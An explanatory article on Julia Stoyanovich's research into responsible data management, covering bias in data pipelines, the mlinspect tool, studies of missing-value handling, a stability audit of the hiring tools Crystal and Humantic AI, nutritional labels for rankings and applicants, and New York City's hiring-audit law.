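# Julia Stoyanovich on responsible data management and algorithmic accountability

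## Who is Julia Stoyanovich, and why does she say responsible AI starts with data?

Julia Stoyanovich is a computer scientist at New York University (NYU) who studies how to ensure that software used to judge people is fair and open to challenge. Much of her research is in data management, the branch of computing that deals with databases. She studied computer science at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst and at Columbia University, where she earned her doctorate. The NYU Center for Data Science's profile *Julia Stoyanovich* lists her as an associate professor in engineering, computer science and data science and as director of the university's Center for Responsible AI. Her stated goal is to make "Responsible AI" synonymous with "AI". She has also served on a New York City task force on automated decisions and co-written "Data, Responsibly", a series of comics about data science.

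Most research on fairness in machine learning starts from a finished dataset and asks how to train or adjust a model (the statistical rule that software derives from past data) so that it treats groups alike. Stoyanovich thinks this starts too late. In *Responsible Data Management* (2022), she, Abiteboul and colleagues call this stage the "last mile" of data analysis. They argue that the choices people make while collecting and preparing data profoundly affect how fair, robust and interpretable a system is, and that its builders remain responsible for it after they put it to use. They wrote for fellow database researchers because they saw data-management software as a natural central point for enforcing rules.

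Their subject is the automated decision system, software that makes decisions about people or helps others make them. Their working definition is a little narrower. It covers systems that process data about people, contribute to decisions that matter to their lives and livelihoods, combine human and automated judgement, and aim for efficiency and, where applicable, equitable access to opportunity. A résumé screener qualifies, but a calculator does not because it has no context of use. They also deliberately exclude fully autonomous machines such as self-driving cars. It doesn't matter whether the software contains AI, since all these systems depend on data and so have a data lifecycle, the sequence from collecting data through cleaning, joining and analysis to use and reuse. Responsible data management means building fairness, transparency and data protection into every step.

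### Three kinds of bias

"Bias" covers several different faults, and the remedy depends on the fault. Stoyanovich and colleagues use a classification that Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 1996, and they illustrate it with examples from hiring.

Pre-existing bias comes from society and reaches the system through its input data. Suppose an employer screens applicants by their score on the SAT, the American college admissions test. Average mathematics scores differ across racial groups, and so does the shape of the distribution. Someone who accepts the scores as accurate will see no need to correct them, but someone who believes they mostly reflect preparation courses and family circumstances will regard them as biased. That person may pick the top performers within each group or ignore the score.

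Technical bias is bias introduced or worsened by data processing or system design. Suppose a job application form offers two options for gender and lets people leave the field blank. Equal numbers of men and women apply, but women leave the field blank more often. A common setting in data science software fills each blank with the most frequent recorded value, in this case "male", so women who didn't give their gender are recorded as men. Non-binary applicants who leave the field blank because neither option fits are also recorded as men. This can happen even if nobody involved is prejudiced. Screen layout can have a similar effect, because a ranked list must place one of two equally suitable candidates above the other, and attention drops steeply from each rank to the next.

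Emergent bias appears once people use the system. If a hiring tool keeps placing applicants of one demographic profile at the top and managers trust its recommendations, their choices feed back into the process and the workforce grows less diverse over time. The authors consider this kind of bias particularly hard to detect because it happens outside the software.

The three kinds of bias overlap. The authors borrow an example from Bogen and Rieke's 2018 study of hiring algorithms, in which an employer's performance reviews favour men, and a model that learns from the firm's "high performers" predicts that men will perform better. The skewed reviews are pre-existing bias. They also become emergent bias if the next set of high performers comes from the people hired on the model's advice.

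### Why a correction to the final model comes too late

The article uses the example of Ann, an imaginary data scientist at a job-search platform. Her software estimates what salary a job seeker would expect and uses that estimate to match people with openings. She finds that it is less accurate for older job seekers, whom it often matches with jobs that pay less than they would expect. Older applicants had left "years of experience" blank more often, for fear of age discrimination, and Ann had told the software to fill each blank with the most common value. That value was too low for them, so their estimated salaries were too low. Ann could try to adjust the model until its errors evened out across age groups, but the data would still understate older applicants' experience.

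This also happens in a second way. In a hypothetical example, a table holds 500 applicants from each of two groups, and an analyst drops every row that lacks a work history.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in the table | 500 | 500 |
| Rows that lack a work history | 25 (5%) | 150 (30%) |
| Rows left | 475 | 350 |
| Share of the rows left | 57.6% | 42.4% |
| Selected, if the model picks 20% of the rows left | 95 | 70 |
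| Selected, as a share of all who applied | 19% | 14% |

Group B's share has fallen from 50% to about 42% before anyone trains a model. Suppose an engineer then tests the finished system and finds that it selects exactly 20% of each group in the remaining data. But among everyone who applied, the rates are 19% and 14%, and no adjustment to the model can close that gap for the 150 missing people, because their records never reach it. If the table is used only to train the model, the harm is different. The model has fewer examples of group B to learn from, and those examples are all people with complete work histories, who may not be typical of the group.

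Stoyanovich and colleagues point out that a training set in which 0.2% of the people are Native Americans may match the proportions of the population and still contain so few of them that the system ignores them as outliers. The remedy they describe, collecting more data on thinly covered groups, also comes before training. In experiments by Asudeh and colleagues, this made a classifier more accurate for minority groups.

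### How mlinspect finds the faulty step

Such shifts are easy to miss because a data pipeline, the chain of operations that turns raw tables into a model's input, usually runs through several software libraries and changes the form of the data on the way. In *Lightweight Inspection of Data Preprocessing in Native Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021), Grafberger, Stoyanovich and Schelter introduced mlinspect, a Python library for catching these shifts.

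1. The data scientist names the attributes to watch, such as age group and race, and chooses which checks to run. The pipeline's own code stays as it is.
2. mlinspect wraps the function calls in the script so that it can capture what goes into each operation and what comes out, and then runs the script once.
3. During that run it recognises the operations (a join of two tables, a filter, the filling-in of blanks) and records them as a graph that shows which one feeds which.
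4. It keeps track of the group to which each row belongs. If the script deletes the column for age, mlinspect attaches the value to the row as a hidden note and carries the note through all later operations.
5. After each operation it counts the groups among the rows that come out. At the end it compares the counts from step to step and alerts the user wherever the proportions have changed by more than a set threshold.

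In the invented example, the split would be 50/50 before the analyst drops the incomplete rows and 57.6/42.4 afterwards. The user would get a warning about this shift of 7.6 percentage points if the threshold were five points, but not if it were ten.

In the paper's medical example, a script predicts which patients are at risk of serious complications. It is legally required to work equally well across ages and races, but its few dozen lines of ordinary code contain six potential faults. Joining patients to their clinical histories and filtering them by county may each remove more people from some groups than from others. The script discards the age column, which makes the loss hard to notice later. It also fills in missing values of race with the most common one, uses race as an input, which the law may forbid, and converts surnames into numbers using a resource that may lack rare non-Western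 names.

Grafberger and colleagues timed mlinspect on tables of 1,000 to a million rows and found that the extra running time grew roughly in line with the number of rows. They did not test whether people who use the tool end up with fairer systems, and the 2021 prototype could not yet handle custom functions, loops or branches. The tool also cannot distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. For example, a hospital that serves only one county has good reason to filter by county, even if this changes the age distribution. In a companion paper, *mlinspect*, Grafberger, Guha and colleagues acknowledge that no one can fully automate the detection of bias. Grafberger (2024), in *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans*, extends the idea with software that automatically rewrites a pipeline to run what-if analyses.

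### What to do about missing values

The usual alternative to dropping incomplete rows is to fill the blanks with estimates, which statisticians call imputation. Ann's case shows that this can go wrong too, so the choice of method matters. *Still More Shades of Null* (Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 ways of handling missing values, including deletion. Stoyanovich is one of its four authors.

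The study builds on the statistician Donald Rubin's classification of the reasons data go missing. If clerical errors wipe out some applicants' salaries, the blanks have nothing to do with the data, and P(*R* | *X*) = P(*R*), where *X* is the data and *R* is the pattern of blanks. If people with little experience tend to withhold their salary, and the table records experience, then the observed data, *X*obs, explain the blanks, and P(*R* | *X*) = P(*R* | *X*obs). In the hardest case, people withhold their salary because it is low, and nothing else in the table accounts for this. Real data often mix all three, and the mixture may change between when a firm trains a model and when it uses it.

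Khan and colleagues took seven complete datasets, from fields such as lending, hiring and healthcare, and removed values according to ten scenarios. In scenarios where the gaps depended on observed attributes, they removed more values from disadvantaged groups wherever the data allowed. They then applied the 15 methods, trained six types of model and compared these with models trained on the complete data, running 29,736 pipelines in total. They scored each model on correctness, using F1 (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses), and on fairness, mainly by the gap between groups in the share of qualified people the model accepts. They also scored stability by training 50 versions of a model on random parts of the data. If 45 versions accept a person and five reject them, the score is (45 − 5)/50, or 0.8.

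No method performed best in every case. Deletion did worst on correctness, losing up to 0.1 in F1 on a small diabetes dataset in the hardest of Rubin's cases, and the authors head their summary "Do not drop your nulls!" ("null" is the database term for a blank). They also advise against deletion on fairness grounds, though their evidence there is weaker. On a bank marketing dataset, deletion made the model fairer because the rows it removed belonged to disadvantaged people who had withheld information that could hurt their chances. Across the whole study, the correlation between deletion and the main fairness score was close to zero (between −0.015 and 0.028), though a pooled figure can hide opposite effects in different datasets.

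These results partly support the claim that fairness depends on data preparation. When the pattern of missing values was the same in training and testing, nearly all the methods produced models about as fair as one trained on complete data. The dataset and the type of model mattered more than the method of filling gaps, which is evidence against the strongest reading of Stoyanovich's argument. When the pattern changed between training and testing, fairness was highly sensitive to the change and followed no consistent trend. Khan and colleagues call this a cause for concern because such changes are likely in practice, and a method that looks fair during development may not stay fair in use.

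Methods that recovered the true values well did not reliably produce better or fairer models. On the diabetes data, one simple method scored near zero at recovering missing categories, yet the models trained on its output did about as well as the others. A team therefore has to test the finished model as well as its data cleaning. Longer training did not guarantee better results either. On the largest dataset, the slowest method needed about 29 hours of training and the simplest ones about a second, but the simple methods were often competitive on large datasets.

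The researchers created all the missing values in the study themselves, because they knew of no dataset with natural, documented gaps of the kinds they wanted to compare. They argue that their figures probably understate the real damage, assuming that artificial errors only add to the unknown ones already present.

### Official statistics and AI

The data lifecycle includes reuse, and Stoyanovich presented this part of her argument at UN headquarters in February 2026. According to NYU Tandon's *From Brooklyn to the United Nations*, she gave a talk titled "From Open Data to Responsible Reuse" to senior officials of national statistical agencies. The talk was apparently part of a seminar on making official statistics ready for AI, a side event of the UN Statistical Commission that the United Nations dates to 27 February.

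Her example was a user who asks an AI system about the trend in a country's gross domestic product. The answer may sound confident while it mixes old releases with new ones, ignores revisions and omits the margin of uncertainty and the name of the office that produced the figures. This error arises in much the same way as Ann's, although it is not bias in the article's sense because it discriminates against nobody. Each figure may have been right when the office published it, but software introduces the error by combining them. Stoyanovich expects the stakes to rise as AI agents act on such answers without a person in between.

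She told the statisticians that "openness is no longer the end of the story." In her view, they must become stewards of what they publish. She proposed that they attach machine-readable "nutritional labels" stating the data's source, age, uncertainty and conditions of use. She also wanted a way to report errors to the source. NYU Tandon's *AI Readiness for Official Data and Statistics* sums up her keynote as a call to treat metadata, or data about data, as dynamic and more than documentation.

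The GDP query is an illustration, and how often AI systems garble official figures in this way would need to be measured. Stoyanovich herself pointed to a weakness in the proposal when she spoke of "systems we do not control". A label preserves context only if the companies that build those systems choose to read it and pass it on. The seminar's programme, in UN Web TV's *(Part 1) Friday Seminar on Emerging Issues*, mentions stronger measures, including enforceable licences and standards for testing AI-mediated results.

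### What better data cannot settle

Even a perfect record of where data came from does not settle what a fair decision would be. Stoyanovich and colleagues compare data to a mirror. A reflection may look distorted because the mirror is warped, because the world it reflects is unjust, or for both reasons, and nobody can tell which from the reflection alone. They conclude that science cannot verify whether pre-existing bias is present, so people have to postulate it from their beliefs about the world. Any technical correction is only as valid as those beliefs.

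In her slides for *Responsible Data Management*, Stoyanovich gives an example from her work with Yang and Gkatzelis. An employer wants to select four candidates with the highest possible total score, including two of each gender and at least one of each race. The best-scoring selection that meets these quotas includes the top White and male candidates but passes over the top Black, Asian and female ones. This is unfair only if one believes that scores are better for comparing candidates within a group than across groups, because effort is relative to circumstance. Based on that belief, the researchers add a constraint that protects the strongest members of each group.

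The authors propose stating such beliefs openly. One technique they favour is a causal diagram, which uses arrows to show what influences what. At a moving company, gender may affect hiring through the ability to lift heavy things, and it may also have a direct effect. An employer might accept the first path as legitimate and rule out the second. With the diagram, others can see that choice and dispute it, for example by asking how much lifting the job really requires.

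They leave the choice to "individuals, groups, and society at large", who are to reach a consensus, and insist that a person must always be accountable for what the system decides. They say little about what to do when people keep disagreeing. Employers have to rank applicants in the meantime, so someone will pick a definition of fairness without a consensus. In the authors' view, that person should at least state the assumptions behind the choice and answer for the results.

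## How did she test hiring tools, and what does she think applicants should be told?

Employers have to answer for the choices their hiring software makes, but they rarely have a way to check them. Between November 2020 and September 2021, Stoyanovich and six colleagues, including a sociologist, an industrial psychologist and an investigative journalist, tested two products, Humantic AI and Crystal, from the outside. Both turn text from a job seeker's résumé or LinkedIn page into personality scores, which employers can use to rank applicants by how well they match an ideal profile. *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) reports that Humantic AI named Apple, PayPal and McKinsey as users, and that Crystal claimed 90% of Fortune 500 companies used its product. Neither vendor separated hiring from other uses,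 such as sales, in these claims.

### Why the team tested the vendors' own assumptions

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether personality tests belong in hiring. A 1965 review found little evidence that the tests predict job performance. A later model, the Big Five, won wider acceptance in the 1990s, but critics remain. Crystal and Humantic AI both report scores on DiSC (Dominance, Influence, Steadiness and Conscientiousness), an older scheme whose own website advises against using it to screen applicants. Humantic AI also reports Big Five scores.

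Rhea and colleagues asked what has to be true for the products to work as sold. Both products let an employer rank a candidate scored from a résumé against one scored from a LinkedIn page, which makes sense only if the same person would get about the same score from either source. The file format of a résumé shouldn't matter either, and the same file should get the same score next month. Someone who believes in personality tests has to accept these conditions as much as a sceptic does. An audit that attacked personality testing itself would have joined the argument among psychologists, and a vendor could have answered by citing those who defend the tests.

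This is a stability audit, which tests whether a tool's output stays the same when only irrelevant features of the input change. It helps assess validity, which is whether a tool measures or predicts what it is said to. A bathroom scale that shows a different weight each time you step on it can't be measuring your weight.

### How the audit worked

The team recruited 94 people, of whom 89 supplied résumés, 92 LinkedIn pages and 32 Twitter accounts. They bought ordinary subscriptions, for $2,250 and $754, and submitted pairs of inputs that differed, as far as possible, in only one respect. They then compared the two sets of scores in two ways.

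Rank-order stability concerns whether people keep their places relative to one another. The team measured it with Spearman's rank correlation, which in the absence of ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of people and *d* is the difference between a person's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the order is identical, and a value near 0 means that one order reveals almost nothing about the other. If five applicants keep their places except that the top two swap, ρ is 0.9. The team took its thresholds from a standard psychometrics textbook, which gives 0.90 as the "bare minimum" for decisions about individuals and 0.95 as the desirable standard.

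Locational stability concerns whether one version of the input generally earns higher scores than the other. If everyone gained two points, their ranks would stay the same, but the shift would still matter if an employer compared scores across versions. The team used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the median difference between paired scores is zero. Because some results will look significant by chance when many tests are run, the team tightened the usual 0.05 threshold. The stricter of its two corrections divided the threshold by the number of tests, which was 20 for Crystal and 99 for Humantic AI.

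A product failed a comparison if even one trait fell below 0.90 or shifted significantly under the lenient correction. This rule is demanding, and Humantic AI had more chances to fail because it had nine traits to Crystal's four.

### What the two products did

The table gives the lowest and highest rank correlation among the traits in each comparison.

| Comparison | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
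| Same résumé in two file formats | 0.822 to 0.911–0.918 for the steadier traits | 0.982 to 0.998 |
| Résumé with and without a LinkedIn address | not tested | 0.077 to 0.688 |
| Résumé and LinkedIn page of the same person | 0.233 to 0.526 | 0.177 to 0.712 |
| Same résumé, 31 days apart | identical | 0.962 to 0.998 |
| Same person's LinkedIn page, 7 to 10 months apart | 0.531 to 0.868 | 0.225 to 0.768 |

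Stoyanovich has repeatedly cited the finding that Crystal often scored the same résumé differently as a PDF and as raw text. (The team gave Humantic AI an easier test, comparing PDF with Word.) A change in Crystal's software could have contributed to the differences, because the team scored the PDFs by mid-January 2021 and the raw text around the end of March. The team considers this unlikely because Crystal gave the same text identical scores a month later, but that check would not have detected an update in February.

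The comparison between résumés and LinkedIn pages is stronger evidence against Crystal. The team scored both on the same day, within two weeks of receiving the résumés, and no trait came near 0.90. Yet Crystal's median scores hardly moved. Dominance was 5 in every run, and Conscientiousness stayed between 59 and 62. An employer who looked only at the medians would not have noticed that individual applicants' rankings had changed.

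With Humantic AI, adding a LinkedIn address to the top of a résumé raised the median Extraversion score from 4.14 to 6.38 on a ten-point scale. According to the paper's main text, the two versions were scored about four months apart, but its table of run dates shows a gap of about two weeks. Scores for unchanged résumés before and after that period correlated at 0.962 or better, so changes in the software over time can explain little of the difference.

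The likely cause is that Humantic AI read the LinkedIn page instead of the résumé. This would also have inflated the correlations between results from résumés and those from LinkedIn pages, since 57 of the 84 résumés in that comparison contained a LinkedIn address. Among the 27 people whose résumés did not mention LinkedIn, the correlations ranged from −0.310 to 0.297, far below the threshold, though the group is small.

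The researchers then used their own accounts to examine how the software joined the two sources. They submitted a résumé with an email address and a LinkedIn address, then a blank page with only the email address. Humantic AI produced the same personality profile for the blank page, including details from LinkedIn. The link also worked in reverse. After the team submitted a linked résumé containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial", the score for the LinkedIn page changed.

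Some links were wrong. One participant had listed contact details for referees, and Humantic AI linked a referee's email address to the participant's LinkedIn page. If the referee later sent a résumé to an employer, the tool could have returned the participant's personality scores. The abstract calls such links "often incorrect", while the introduction says they are "sometimes" incorrect. "Sometimes" is safer because the paper describes individual cases and gives no error rate. The company's opt-out form also appeared not to work, since scores remained after the team used it.

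Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate. The team declined in order to stay independent, giving up possible access to the model and its data. They had no reason to think the company changed its software in response, but they could not rule it out. By December 2022, Humantic AI was describing its product as a personality tool for sales in a blog post, *Professor Michal Kosinski Breaks Down How Personality AI Works* (2022), which does not connect that description to the audit.

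### Stability is not enough

Stability is necessary for validity but does not prove it. A tool that scored applicants by the number of letters in their surname would pass all of these tests and still be useless. Failing a test is more informative than passing one. In classical test theory, if two measurements are equally good and their errors are independent, the correlation between them equals the square of each one's correlation with the true trait. Crystal's 0.233 for Dominance would then mean that each score correlates with the trait at only about 0.48. This estimate is rough, because the audit used rank correlations and one source may be better than the other, but the two sources cannot both be accurate measures of the same trait.

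Newer tools ask applicants questions through a chatbot, but they still need to predict something that matters to an employer. *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* found that a chatbot's scores agreed well with established measures for some traits, particularly Extraversion and Conscientiousness. The scores were also less affected than traditional tests by people presenting themselves in a good light, but they did not significantly predict real-world outcomes.

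The audit also cannot show how the products treat older workers or most minority groups, because its participants were 21 to 40 years old, with an average age of 26, and only 3% were Black. The team did not test the "job fit" and "match" scores that employers use to rank people, so it could not measure discrimination or count how many applicants would have lost an interview. The result for LinkedIn pages over time is open to dispute, because people update their pages and the new text might deserve a different score. Rhea and colleagues count the result as a failure because neither vendor told employers when a score expires.

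The findings also describe software from 2020 and 2021, and later updates could have fixed or worsened any of these faults. The method will probably stay useful for longer. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) turned it into a general procedure with open-source code in a companion article, *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction*. An auditor only needs to submit inputs and read numerical scores, so the procedure could work on a hiring tool built on a language model without access to the model's internals.

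### From a label for rankings to labels for applicants

An applicant can't run such an audit, and sees at most one result from one input. Stoyanovich proposes a nutritional label, a short, standard disclosure of what went into a dataset, model or decision. She compares it to the label on packaged food, without which a shopper would need a chemistry lab to learn the ingredients.

She and her colleagues first built one for rankings. Yang, Stoyanovich and colleagues (2018), in *A Nutritional Label for Rankings*, presented Ranking Facts, a web tool that takes a table of people or things and a scoring formula and produces a label with several panels:

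- **Recipe:** the attributes in the formula and the weight of each, which together show what the designer intended to reward.
- **Ingredients:** the attributes most strongly associated with a high rank, whether or not they are in the formula.
- **Stability:** how easily a small change in the data or weights would reorder the list. If neighbouring scores are almost equal, a tiny change is enough.
- **Fairness:** statistical tests of whether a protected group appears in high positions as often as one would expect.
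- **Diversity:** each category's share of the top ten and of the whole list.

In their example, a ranking of American computer science departments, the formula gave weight to students' scores on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. But GRE scores were not among the attributes that most affected the result, because they were much the same in the top ten as elsewhere. The top ten also contained only large departments. A reader could not have learned either fact from the formula alone. The prototype could test fairness only between two groups at a time, so it could handle gender recorded as two categories but not the full range of ethnicities.

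Stoyanovich proposes two labels for job seekers, which she set out in the Wall Street Journal in 2021 and later in testimony to New York City officials. *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich* (Stoyanovich, 2023), which includes her statements from the previous year, describes a "posting label" that people would see before applying. It would summarise the screening process and the qualifications or characteristics the tool screens for. A deaf applicant who learns from the label that software will analyse a video interview could ask for another form of assessment.

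The "decision label" goes to applicants the employer turns down. It covers how their qualifications measured up to the job requirements, how they compared with other applicants, and how the software obtained its information. The last item matters most for the faults the audit found. A referee whose profile came from someone else's LinkedIn page would have no other way to find out, and could use the label to demand a correction. Instability would be harder to spot, because applicants would not see the score another file format would have produced.

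Stoyanovich thinks a good label should be comprehensible, meaning short, simple and clear. It should also be actionable, so that a rejected applicant might learn, for example, that a certification exam would improve their chances next time. Finally, it should be comparable, so that people can see where they stand across vendors and positions. This implies a common standard. She also wants employers to disclose why each characteristic is relevant to the job. Such disclosure is important for personality tools, because a person told that their Steadiness score was too low can do little except reword their résumé.

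### A label for recruiters

Recruiters and applicants need different information. Stoyanovich worked with the sociologist Mona Sloane and others on an approach they call contextual transparency, which fits the label to a particular profession and tool. According to NYU Tandon's *Better transparency*, designers first interview or survey people to learn who uses the system and what those users need to know. They then study the system's inputs and outputs, and finally tie the disclosure to an outcome, such as a more diverse pool of candidates.

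The study examines LinkedIn Recruiter, a search tool in which recruiters combine keywords with AND, OR and NOT and receive a ranked list of people. The recruiters checked the results and went back to adjust their keywords rather than trusting the ranking blindly. They told the researchers that the tool's opacity made it harder to recruit for diversity.

The proposed label has a "passive" part, which describes how the tool works in general, and an "active" part, which changes with each search. If a recruiter searched for "engineer AND Python NOT manager", the active part might show that "NOT manager" removes people who once managed a small team, and the recruiter could then drop that term. The researchers suggested evaluating the label with interviews, work diaries and, if possible, a controlled comparison of two versions of the tool. An outside team would need LinkedIn's cooperation to build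 the label into the product, and HR Dive could not immediately reach the company for comment when the proposal came out in March 2023. Sloane has since taken the approach further with other colleagues. Simpson, Ermovick and Sloane (2025), in *Human Resource Management and AI*, present a contextual transparency database for the profession.

### Would people use the labels, and who carries the burden?

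Labels help only the applicants who read them. There is little evidence from users, and it mostly concerns people who make decisions. Data Responsibly's *Principles for Making Transparent Algorithmic Systems*, a design guide, describes users who felt more confident in their own judgement but liked having a system's explanation as a "potential backup". This fits the recruiters' habit of checking results, but it doesn't show that applicants filling in many forms would read a posting label, or that reading one would change what they do. The Ranking Facts paper demonstrated a tool and did not report a test with users. Stoyanovich wants job seekers to help design and test the labels, which is the right way to find out whether the labels help them.

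*When Is More Information Actually Helpful?*, a Boston University interview about disclosure and consumer behaviour, recommends framing information around what each audience cares about. A disabled applicant may want to know what form a test takes, and a career changer which certificates are required. Contextual transparency also favours this kind of tailoring. But the more a label is tailored to its reader, the harder it is to compare with other labels. A fixed core with optional detail might make labels both relevant and comparable, though that would also need testing.

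Labels can be useful even if few applicants read them. In NYU Tandon's *Hiring and AI*, Stoyanovich points out that managers often don't know what data their screening tools use. A label would show managers the factors and let them decide whether to change any. For example, an employer who has to write down that a tool screens for "Dominance" may question the reason for using that trait.

The other objection is that disclosure leaves applicants to protect themselves. Stoyanovich clearly thinks the vendor should produce the information. Yang and colleagues argue that outside checks put a significant burden on users, and that the vendor should carry it because the vendor can better explain the result. Stoyanovich and Howe also place the burden on the producer of a ranking in *Refining the Concept of a Nutritional Label for Data and Models*.

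Applicants may find it hard to act on this information. In the ADM+S Centre's *AI personality tests for hiring are here. Now what?* (2024), Stoyanovich says that people who distrust a tool could choose not to apply, or could ask for a different kind of screening. If they don't apply, they lose the chance at the job, and avoiding one employer helps less as more employers use similar software. Rhea and colleagues cite an estimate by the head of the job site ZipRecruiter that software reads 75% to 100% of submitted résumés. Asking for different screening works only if the employer agrees, and applicants may fear that asking will count against them.

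The objection therefore succeeds against labels alone, but in her testimony Stoyanovich also called for audits of whether hiring tools work, and said that tools as unstable as these two "cannot be allowed to proliferate". The audit of these two tools is a good argument for requiring both labels and audits, since it took seven researchers, 94 volunteers and about $3,000 in subscriptions to find faults that no single applicant could have seen.

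## What did she want from New York City's hiring audit law, and what did it achieve?

Employers have little reason to commission audits or give applicants labels unless a law makes them. In 2021 New York City became the first place to pass a law requiring bias audits of commercial hiring software. Stoyanovich had already advised the city as a member of its Automated Decision Systems Task Force, set up in 2018 to recommend how city agencies should handle these systems. The members struggled to agree on which software counted as one. In her *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before New York City Council Committee on Technology* (2020), she told the council that the task force had recommended educating the public, and that she had not yet seen the city act on its advice. According to *Auditing Work* (2024), an interview study, the campaign to regulate the city's own systems eventually produced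 a law that covered only commercial hiring tools.

### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) covers automated employment decision tools, meaning software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and substantially helps to make hiring or promotion decisions. An employer or employment agency that uses one has three main duties:

- An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year.
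- The employer must post a summary of the results on its website.
- At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city about it, including which qualifications and characteristics it will assess.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. The employer is responsible for complying, even though a vendor usually built the tool.

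The law took effect on January 1, 2023, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it only on July 5, 2023, after two drafts of the rules. The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law applies to jobs based at least part time in a city office, to remote jobs tied to such an office, and to employment agencies in the city. The law protects only people who have applied for a specific position, so an employer can use software to search a résumé bank or invite applications without an audit.

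### What the audit measures

The audit looks for disparate impact, a markedly worse outcome for one protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the measure, called the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group.

If a tool selects 80 of 200 men and 45 of 150 women, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, and the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look more closely. The city's law sets no such threshold, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 has complied and may keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

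For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. This can hide a gap among the highest scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1, even if the 20 highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only those 20.

Auditors must calculate ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these. In the department's invented example of a tool that scores "culture fit", women have a ratio of 0.82 compared with men, which looks acceptable, but Asian women have a ratio of 0.33 compared with the highest-scoring groups. The ratios mean little for small groups. In the same example, three of the four Pacific Islander men and two of the four Pacific Islander women score above the median, and this difference of one person lowers the women's ratio from 1.00 to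 0.67.

Now suppose the tool ignores the applications and picks 40% of people by lottery. It would select about 80 of the 200 men and 60 of the 150 women, so the ratio would be close to 1 and the tool would look fair, even though it was useless for finding good candidates. This is why Stoyanovich wanted auditors to check whether a tool finds promising candidates "better than a random coin flip". Humantic AI and Crystal, whose scores her team found unstable, could also have had ratios close to 1 if their errors fell evenly across groups.

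### What Stoyanovich asked for

In November 2020 Stoyanovich strongly supported the bill, but she warned that it needed much more work for audits to be "more than a rubber stamp". She told those who thought the city couldn't afford oversight during the pandemic that nobody would sell medicine or build a bridge without knowing that it worked and was safe. She wanted audits to cover more kinds of discrimination and to report whether a tool works, whether the features it uses are relevant to the job, and whether the people it was tested on resemble New Yorkers. She also asked for uniform public criteria, explanations for applicants, and public education.

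One of her examples of what the law leaves out is job advertising, which reaches people before they apply. The law protects them only once they have applied. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University created fake web users who differed only in their stated gender. Google showed the male group advertisements for a coaching service for high-paying executive jobs 1,852 times, and the female group 318 times.

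In March 2021 Stoyanovich, Alexandra Reeve Givens and the journalist Hilke Schellmann argued for legislation in the New York Times. Their article was about racism and sexism, but the most prominent thread in the readers' comments was about age discrimination, and Stoyanovich later cited it when she asked the city to cover age. In September 2021 she published a Wall Street Journal article on labels for job seekers.

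The council passed the law that November, and she turned to the rules. In June 2022 she repeated her three requests from 2020 and cited her team's audit as evidence. In November 2022 her priority was getting job seekers involved. She said that vendors, employers and firms hoping to sell audits had dominated the discussion, while the people the law was meant to protect had hardly been heard.

By January 2023, her top priority was notice to candidates, because the rule-making had dealt almost entirely with bias audits. She called those audits "by far not the only or, in my opinion, the most important" part of the law. She expected good notices to help expose tools that measure nothing useful. The table compares her four recommendations from that month with what the city later required.

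| Her recommendation in January 2023 | What the city required from July 2023 |
|---|---|
| Specific, understandable notice, with labels before screening and after a decision | Notice before screening only, and a general notice on the employer's website is enough |
| Audits of whether tools work | No such test |
| A role for job seekers and employees in setting standards for audits and notices | No role beyond the public hearings and comments |
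| Audits that cover age, disability and intersectional discrimination | Ratios for sex combined with race or ethnicity, but nothing on age or disability |

The city's December 2022 draft, *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), already required ratios for sex combined with race, so the city can't be said to have adopted that intersectional requirement on her advice the following January. Her complaint that intersectional discrimination was out of scope was wrong for sex combined with race, but it holds for combinations that involve age or disability. The final rules set a minimum, and an auditor may test more, but nobody has to pay for the additional tests.

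### Too broad or too narrow?

Businesses at the January 2023 hearing mostly worried about cost and delay. In the department's transcript, *DCWP Rules Hearing* (2023), the payroll company ADP asked the city to accept internal auditors who had no part in developing the tool. HireVue, which sells video interviews and assessments, warned that the ten-day wait would hurt city residents because employers could hire people from elsewhere sooner. In a written comment on the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the hospital system NYU Langone Health said it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year and needed data analytics to process them.

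The department insisted on outside auditors and kept the ten-business-day notice period, but it lets an employer post one general notice on its website, wait out the period once, and then screen applicants for any later opening without further delay. This largely answers HireVue's objection, but it does not give applicants the specific notice Stoyanovich wanted.

Other speakers thought the rules covered too little. Under the rules, a tool "substantially" assists a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Shea Brown, head of the auditing firm BABL AI, said employers could escape the law by describing a tool's output as one of many factors. Auditors stand to gain from a broad law, but the vendor Pymetrics made much the same complaint, and so did Selvena Brooks-Powers, a council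 member who had voted for the law. Brooks-Powers overstated the problem by saying the draft covered only tools that fully replace or overrule people, since it also covered tools given more weight than any other criterion. The New York Civil Liberties Union also wanted stronger rules. Schwarz wrote for the group in *Testimony Regarding Tackling Bias in Automated Employment Decision Tools* that the law "falls far short" of comprehensive protection.

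The department did close one loophole after the hearing. The draft rules covered only models whose developers had refined them in a particular way, and HireVue itself pointed out that a vendor could avoid the law by skipping that step. The final rules dropped that condition but kept the narrow meaning of "substantially".

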